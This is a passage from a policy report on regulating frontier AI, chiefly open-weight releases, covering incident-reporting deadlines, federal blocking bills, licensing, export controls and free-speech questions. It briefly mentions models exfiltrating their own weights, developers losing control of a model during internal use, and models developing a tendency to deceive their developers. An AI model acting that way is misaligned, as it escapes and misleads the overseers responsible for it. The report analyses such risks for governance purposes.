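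The Code also has a rule that depends on whether a model can be recalled. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, but they are exempt if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. But it also means that each open release can lower the security required for other companies' weaker models.

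### How soon companies must report

Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on what happened. The clock starts when a company learns that its model was involved:

- **Two days:** a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone steals the weights or the model copies them out itself.
- **Ten days:** a person's death.
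- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The deadlines make more sense as a ranking of how much officials could still achieve by acting quickly than as a ranking of permanence, which would put death first. Officials can protect other power stations after one fails, and may be able to find stolen weights before the thief passes them on, but they cannot help someone who has already died.

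"Irreversible" is a hard condition to apply within a two-day deadline, because engineers may not know by then what they can repair. If a cyberattack burns out transformers that take a year to replace, the grid operator will eventually restore the supply, so on a strict reading the disruption is reversible and the shortest deadline does not apply. If reversibility is a matter of cost and delay, the deadline probably does apply. A careful company would report within the two days even if it had not yet settled whether the disruption was irreversible.

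The laws differ most over stolen weights. If a company discovered a theft before anyone had been harmed, SB 1047 would have required it to report within three days, provided that the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Code would give it five days to report a serious breach. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The company could wait until someone was injured and then take up to 15 days to report, or 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger. By then, the thief might have sold copies to several buyers. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a report at the point when a hosted model stops being recallable, although large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights.

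### Publishing a plan and stopping a release

A duty to publish a safety framework is an ex ante rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a framework doesn't by itself stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

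Under SB 53, each large developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and no official has to approve them. The developer must follow its own framework, so a promise to withhold a model is legally binding as long as it remains in the framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

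The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment "before, or concurrently with" the model's release. Publishing both at once does limited harm if the model is hosted, because a critic who finds a mistake in the assessment can still persuade the company to withdraw the model the next day. If the weights are open, other people could download the model before the critic finishes reading. For example, users copied WizardLM-2 within hours, before Microsoft could delete it.

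SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, but even that bill did not require developers to get anyone's permission. The developer would have judged the risk itself and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or an injunction, and courts could have disregarded a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid paying.

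The EU has more power to intervene. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine providers that refuse. A recall order would achieve much less, though, if the model's weights were already public. Signatories to the Code commit not to release a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

### Federal bills that would allow blocking

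The US government used export controls to have two hosted models switched off in June 2026, but Congress has not passed a law written for that purpose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

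The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, is the only one of the three that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Prior approval matters most for open weights, because an objection after release would come too late.

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most freedom. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July 2026, with audits, incident reports and other duties that varied with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops that aim and includes the power to block a model, but still sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the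 MONITOR Act, it relies on independent testers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use is important because developers could lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before its release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

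Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months. Open-weight models have recently been four to eight months behind hosted ones, so an ability found only in hosted models when the bill passes would probably appear in downloadable models before testing began. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost at once. Jacobs describes this power as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That wording fits a cyberattack better than a gradual transfer of power, which might be permanent without ever posing an immediate danger.

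A separate House bill from July 2026 would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Like a European recall order, it would be less effective once a model's weights are public.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. The bill selects systems by what they can do, so officials would not have to predict how large or lasting a harm might be. In this respect it resembles removing a dangerous ability, which is the only control that works against irreversible harm in Nagaraj and Lee's model.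 But it would also prohibit harmless and valuable uses of the same systems.

### What the triggers measure

There is little sign that legislators intended the thresholds for deaths, computing power and revenue as rough substitutes for irreversibility, though they partly work that way, since a harm that kills more than 50 people is certainly irreversible. The AI Act's preamble describes computing power as an approximation of a model's capabilities. In SB 53, legislators say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which explains the revenue test. Only the death threshold concerns the outcome, and it measures the harm's magnitude rather than its reversibility.

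Some hypothetical cases show how far magnitude and permanence can diverge under SB 53:

| Event | Could people undo it? | Does it meet the harm threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone wrecks $1.2 billion of servers, which their owners replace | Largely | Yes |
| A model gives expert help to a poisoner, who kills 40 people with a chemical weapon and injures nobody else | No | No, because there are too few victims |
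| A chatbot contributes to 120 suicides in a year | No | No, because there is no single incident |
| Officials use AI to rig an election and then entrench themselves without violence | Possibly not | No, because nobody dies and no property is lost |
| A developer publishes weights that nobody has yet misused | The copies cannot be recalled | Not by itself, although the developer must consider foreseeable misuse |

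The revenue test may even hinder correction. Because of the judgment-proof problem, economic theory would favour stricter advance rules for companies with few assets, but SB 53 sets lighter rules for companies with lower revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and earned $40 million a year would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but not write a safety framework or publish a risk assessment. Developers that give their weights away may also earn less from them than those that charge for access.

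Computing power has become a less reliable guide to capability. Critics of SB 1047 objected, according to the Carnegie Endowment, that the bill might miss smaller models trained more efficiently while covering routine work. The bill let a state agency revise the threshold number of operations every year, but not replace computing power with another measure. The critics' concern now looks justified. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts operations in the same way, those models fall outside its definition of a frontier model, though they probably still meet Europe's lower threshold.

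SB 53 avoids the flaw in Meta's 2025 policy, under which releasing an open-weight model could make a danger stop counting as new. SB 53 lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is public "from a source other than a foundation model". Information available only from an earlier open-weight model therefore does not qualify.

Legislators had practical reasons for choosing measurable triggers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The harm thresholds are not part of this review. Under SB 53, the department should aim for simple definitions that let a company determine before training or deployment whether the law applies, and that let outsiders verify the answer. A developer can estimate its computing power from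 its training plan, and its accounts show its revenue.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommends combining computing power with other criteria for most purposes rather than relying on one measure. SB 53 draws on this expert group's work.

Irreversibility would be a poor criterion under California's tests. Nobody can know before training whether a model will cause permanent harm, and experts could disagree for years about whether an outcome was reversible. A fine that depended on the answer would be hard to enforce. It is much easier to establish whether a company publishes its weights. The company knows before deployment, the answer is yes or no, and anyone can check by trying to download them.

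The need for measurable triggers therefore explains why the states left out irreversibility, but not why they left out recallability. They probably left out recallability because many researchers and businesses depend on open models and would have opposed a rule aimed at those models. Publication would also be a poor trigger on its own, because most open models are small and do little harm. To single out the dangerous ones, a legislature would still need some measure of what a model can do.

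## Policy proposals: where rules before the fact should apply

Some proposals focus on rules for publishing weights, which apply at the last moment when the developer still controls the model. Others would apply earlier, during training or internal use, or would prepare society for the models instead of restricting them.

### Four decisions a rule could control

A developer decides in turn whether to train a model, use it internally, host it for customers and publish its weights.

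| Decision | What the developer can do if it regrets the decision | What it may be unable to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop and delete the weights | A stolen copy |
| Internal use | Switch the model off | A stolen copy, or flaws the model passed on to software and later models |
| Hosted release | Change or withdraw the model for everyone | All of the above, plus answers that users saved |
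| Release of weights | Delete the official copy | Every copy that anyone downloaded |

Publishing is the clearest one-way step because the developer is certain to lose control of the copies, whereas after the other decisions it loses control only if something goes wrong. Publishing is also deliberate and happens at a known time, so a regulator can require a check beforehand.

However, a check at publication comes too late to prevent theft. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and applies in June to publish it. A thief who copied the weights in February would already have had them for four months. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, points out that developers of hosted models spend heavily on preventing theft. But they have no commercial reason to spend as much as would be justified by the harm a thief might do to other people.

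Internal use can also justify an earlier check. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect that any dangerous properties in models, such as a tendency to deceive their developers, will probably develop during training. A company may then rely on such a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a system in which developers would need government approval to train a model, host it or publish its weights. It takes examples from existing regulation. A nuclear power company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, and a drug has to pass several stages of testing before a company can sell it.

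Regulators cannot test a model when deciding on early approval, because it does not exist yet. Before training, they can examine the company's security, monitoring and plans for the model, but they can find out only later whether the model helps people make weapons. It therefore makes sense to apply security rules from the start of training and wait to judge a model's abilities until someone can measure them.

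### Reviewing or licensing the release of weights

*How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) called the release of weights an "irreversible imposition of risk upon society." Harris, a former Meta employee, proposed pausing open releases and then licensing models above certain thresholds. A developer could publish a model's weights only if removing its safety features would cost about as much as training a similar model from scratch.

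No known safeguard comes close to meeting Harris's condition. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against only a tiny fraction of the training needed to build such a model. The condition would therefore keep the weights of any dangerous model closed for now. Harris also suggested treating a model as higher-risk if it cost more than $100,000 to train, which would include many harmless models.

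The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign it.

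In a statement published by Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei also opposed a ban. A ban on business use would not stop terrorists and criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

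Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with free ones, while Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. This is a reason to check their factual claims, but it doesn't make either argument wrong.

A duty to test is weaker than a licence because testing only shows the government and the public what a model can do, whereas under a licence an official can also refuse permission. Amodei's statement does not set a pass mark or say who would decide whether a model had failed. An essay in Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position, rejecting a ban but proposing that developers of open models be required to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The essay on dri.es would allow officials to block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

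Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model and withholding it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making a model more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small model in February and larger ones over the following months, then the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but a small model's harmlessness is weak evidence that a larger one is safe.

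A developer could instead give the full weights to approved researchers first. One of them might leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA within about a week. If each of 200 laboratories had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%. With ten laboratories, it would be about 5%. Letting researchers study the model on the developer's computers avoids most of this risk but gives them less freedom.

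### Measuring what a model adds

The best-known alternative to a general restriction is to assess how much risk a model adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states what remains uncertain.

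An open model can write convincing fraudulent emails, but criminals already write their own, and mail services block many of them by checking the sender and the links. The added risk may therefore be small even if the model writes very well. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was not good enough to determine the marginal risk of open models.

The US government reached a similar conclusion that year. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, compared restricting model weights with building the government's capacity to monitor open models and respond to new dangers. It noted that a rule on the largest models would not cover the far smaller ones people use to make AI-generated sexual images of children. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes the agency's view that it was "too difficult to conclude" whether open models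 did more harm than good. NTIA recommended leaving weights unrestricted for now.

The main limitation of the marginal-risk test is that it helps assessors decide what to compare, but not what to do when the comparison is inconclusive. In biology, the comparison may usually be inconclusive, as it was in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then supports waiting if the possible harm is very large and more evidence is likely to arrive soon.

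R Street's *Model Panic* raises another question about marginal risk, which is whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser in 2026. R Street argues that such restrictions do not hold for long. But even a short delay can give defenders time to fix flaws.

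### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their proposed law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They count five to ten frontier companies in the United States.

They give OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of what a threshold based on training can miss. This small model, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Models of this kind also do better with more computing power to work through a question, which a measure of training does not capture.

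It is also becoming harder to say what counts as training. If a company uses one model to write training material for another, should it count the computing power used to write that material? If a large model discovers a much cheaper way to build models, should the law cover the resulting cheap models? Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but they also think states might answer them differently and companies would exploit the differences. A company might also try to reclassify its spending, though auditors have more experience with that.

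A rule for the whole company can cover what the company does before release, such as how it protects research secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Such a rule suits the risks of theft and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be.

The approach is less suited to open weights. Suppose a start-up spends $2 million retraining an open-weight model to be better at virology and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would have spent far too little for the law to apply, yet nobody could withdraw the model. The law could also cover dangerous open releases by any company, though this would require some measure of what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models should have a role, but a smaller one.

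### Export controls at points of supply

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints." A chokepoint is a stage of supply that a government can control because few companies operate there. A public download page isn't one, because anyone can host the file elsewhere.

A US rule issued in January 2025 shows how badly aimed controls can backfire. It restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights but exempted published weights, which, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out, gave developers in some countries a reason to publish. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

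An article in Just Security argues that applying controls to published weights would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse by Americans. It recommends assessing each model separately instead.

Chips are a better candidate for a chokepoint. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to crack down on large-scale distillation. These measures could slow the development of powerful models in places American law doesn't reach. But they would slow useful models as much as dangerous ones, and would have little effect on small models people have already downloaded. According to another article in Just Security, export controls will probably provide extra time but not determine which country leads in AI. Cremean (2026), writing in a law journal, wants such controls to be narrow and wants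 regulators to consider how well the controls limit the spread of AI software abroad.

On October 16, 2026, China published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through an online interface (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Its stated purpose is to protect national security and keep core technology in the country, not to prevent misuse. Still, it is stricter about handing over a model than about letting foreigners use one that its provider can switch off.

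### Strengthening society's defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. As models become cheaper to train, stopping their spread gets harder. A policy that depends on secrecy may also fail completely after a single leak, whereas a good spam filter works no matter which model wrote the spam.

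Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a related argument the same year in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly favours spreading defensive AI tools widely, and would abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 industry letter, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

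Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

If the buffer stays at four to eight months, companies that sell synthetic DNA could probably use that time to improve their checks on orders for dangerous sequences. But if a new defence takes 24 months and the buffer lasts six, people will be exposed for 18 months unless work begins 18 months before the ability appears. A defence-first policy therefore also requires governments and DNA suppliers, as well as AI developers, to act in advance.

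These defences also protect against stolen and foreign models, so they are worth having whatever rules apply to model weights. They are less useful against entrenched power, because a ruler who controls the police can dismantle them.

### Free speech

In the United States, the main legal objection to licensing weights is that it may be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication. Courts are usually very reluctant to allow one. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrow rule. The essay concedes that this is contestable.

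Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law would restrict weights because of what they can do, not because of any message they convey.

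The closest precedents concern encryption. In 1996 a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence, and treated the source code as speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version a computer runs. The case is not binding, so the question remains open.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Courts have long required them in other licensing systems. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to prove that a film was unprotected, and it required prompt review by a judge. Under the same rules, an AI regulator could not stop a release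 simply by failing to answer.

The current American system would be hard to defend by that standard. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the government has not published its framework for testing models before release, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. This also makes the framework hard for developers to challenge.

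Mark and Scher expect courts to be stricter if the government classifies AI research as secret. The government would then probably have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Irreversibility would help it meet the last condition, but not the other two. A permanent harm that might happen several years from now would probably not be enough.

### Models from other countries

A national licence can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Restrictions can also help foreign competitors. According to an article in Lawfare, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders. A Japanese laboratory advertised its model as free from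 "the risk of export controls." Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order didn't lead Z.ai to build the model, though it may have affected the release's timing and marketing.

One reply is that other governments also have reasons to restrict weights. In July 2026, CNAS (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps even by barring public release. After the October draft, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described signs of a possible shift in Chinese policy. Amodei accepts that safety tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also be a victim.

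Until then, a national rule is most valuable when a domestic model is well ahead of anything already public.

### Research, competition and independence

Supporters of open models also worry about the harm a restriction would do. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank describes open models as infrastructure for start-ups, security research and competition. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says led to higher prices, less choice and less domestic innovation.

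Countries without a leading developer also have to consider digital sovereignty, their control over the technology they depend on. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks how a ban on open models would affect it. No foreign company can switch off an open model that a government runs itself. CFG, a European think tank, replies that if Europe relied on Chinese open models, it would only replace one dependency with another. This is partly right, since Europe would still need China for the next model, but China couldn't take back the current one.

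A rule limited to the most capable models would avoid much of this loss, because most open models are far less capable. Hedlin suggests the US government should prioritize developing safer open models, which would preserve more of the benefits if developers can find lasting safeguards.

### Whether regulators can predict harm

A licensing agency could also be wrong about which models are dangerous. According to Farahany's summary, the legal scholar Ho argues that policymakers don't understand the technology well enough to predict its harms and should collect reports of harms that have occurred, as drug regulators do.

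Reports are less useful for open weights than for hosted models, because someone who misuses a private copy won't report it. And drug regulators collect reports in addition to approving drugs, not as a substitute.

But the objection is a good reason to review only a few models. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 12 models, of which only about 16% would be dangerous. If the government tested only the most capable models, and 20 of every 100 of those were dangerous, the same test would flag 26 of every 100, of which 69% would be dangerous. The remaining mistakes would do less damage if a flagged model faced a temporary hold and further tests instead of a permanent ban.

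### One uncertain model

Suppose a developer has a new model that, with its safeguards removed, answers questions about viruses better than most experts. A small laboratory trial did not show whether the model helps novices do the physical work. The best open model is slightly less capable. The developer can host the model, delay its release or publish the weights.

| Position | Hosting | Publishing the weights |
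|---|---|---|
| Licensing of weights | Allowed, unless hosting also needs approval | Only with permission |
| Mandatory testing | After tests | After tests, with a delay if the results are bad |
| Staged release | First stage | Only after evidence from earlier stages |
| Export controls | May need a licence for foreign users | Depends on whether the controls cover published weights |
| Regulation of large developers | Allowed under company-wide rules on security and testing | The company decides, unless the law adds a release rule |
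| Marginal-risk test | Allowed | Allowed if the model adds little to existing open models and other tools |
| Defence first | Allowed | Generally allowed, perhaps after a delay to prepare defences |

Most of these positions would allow the developer to host the model with safeguards. They differ mainly on publication, and that difference depends on how much the model helps in a real laboratory and how soon an equally capable open model will appear, both of which are uncertain.

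The developer can do something about the first. If about 6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had, but their laboratory work took only eight weeks. A developer that began recruiting at once might have an answer before open models caught up. If the model proved dangerous, the developer could keep the weights closed and warn DNA suppliers and health agencies to prepare for a similar model from someone else.
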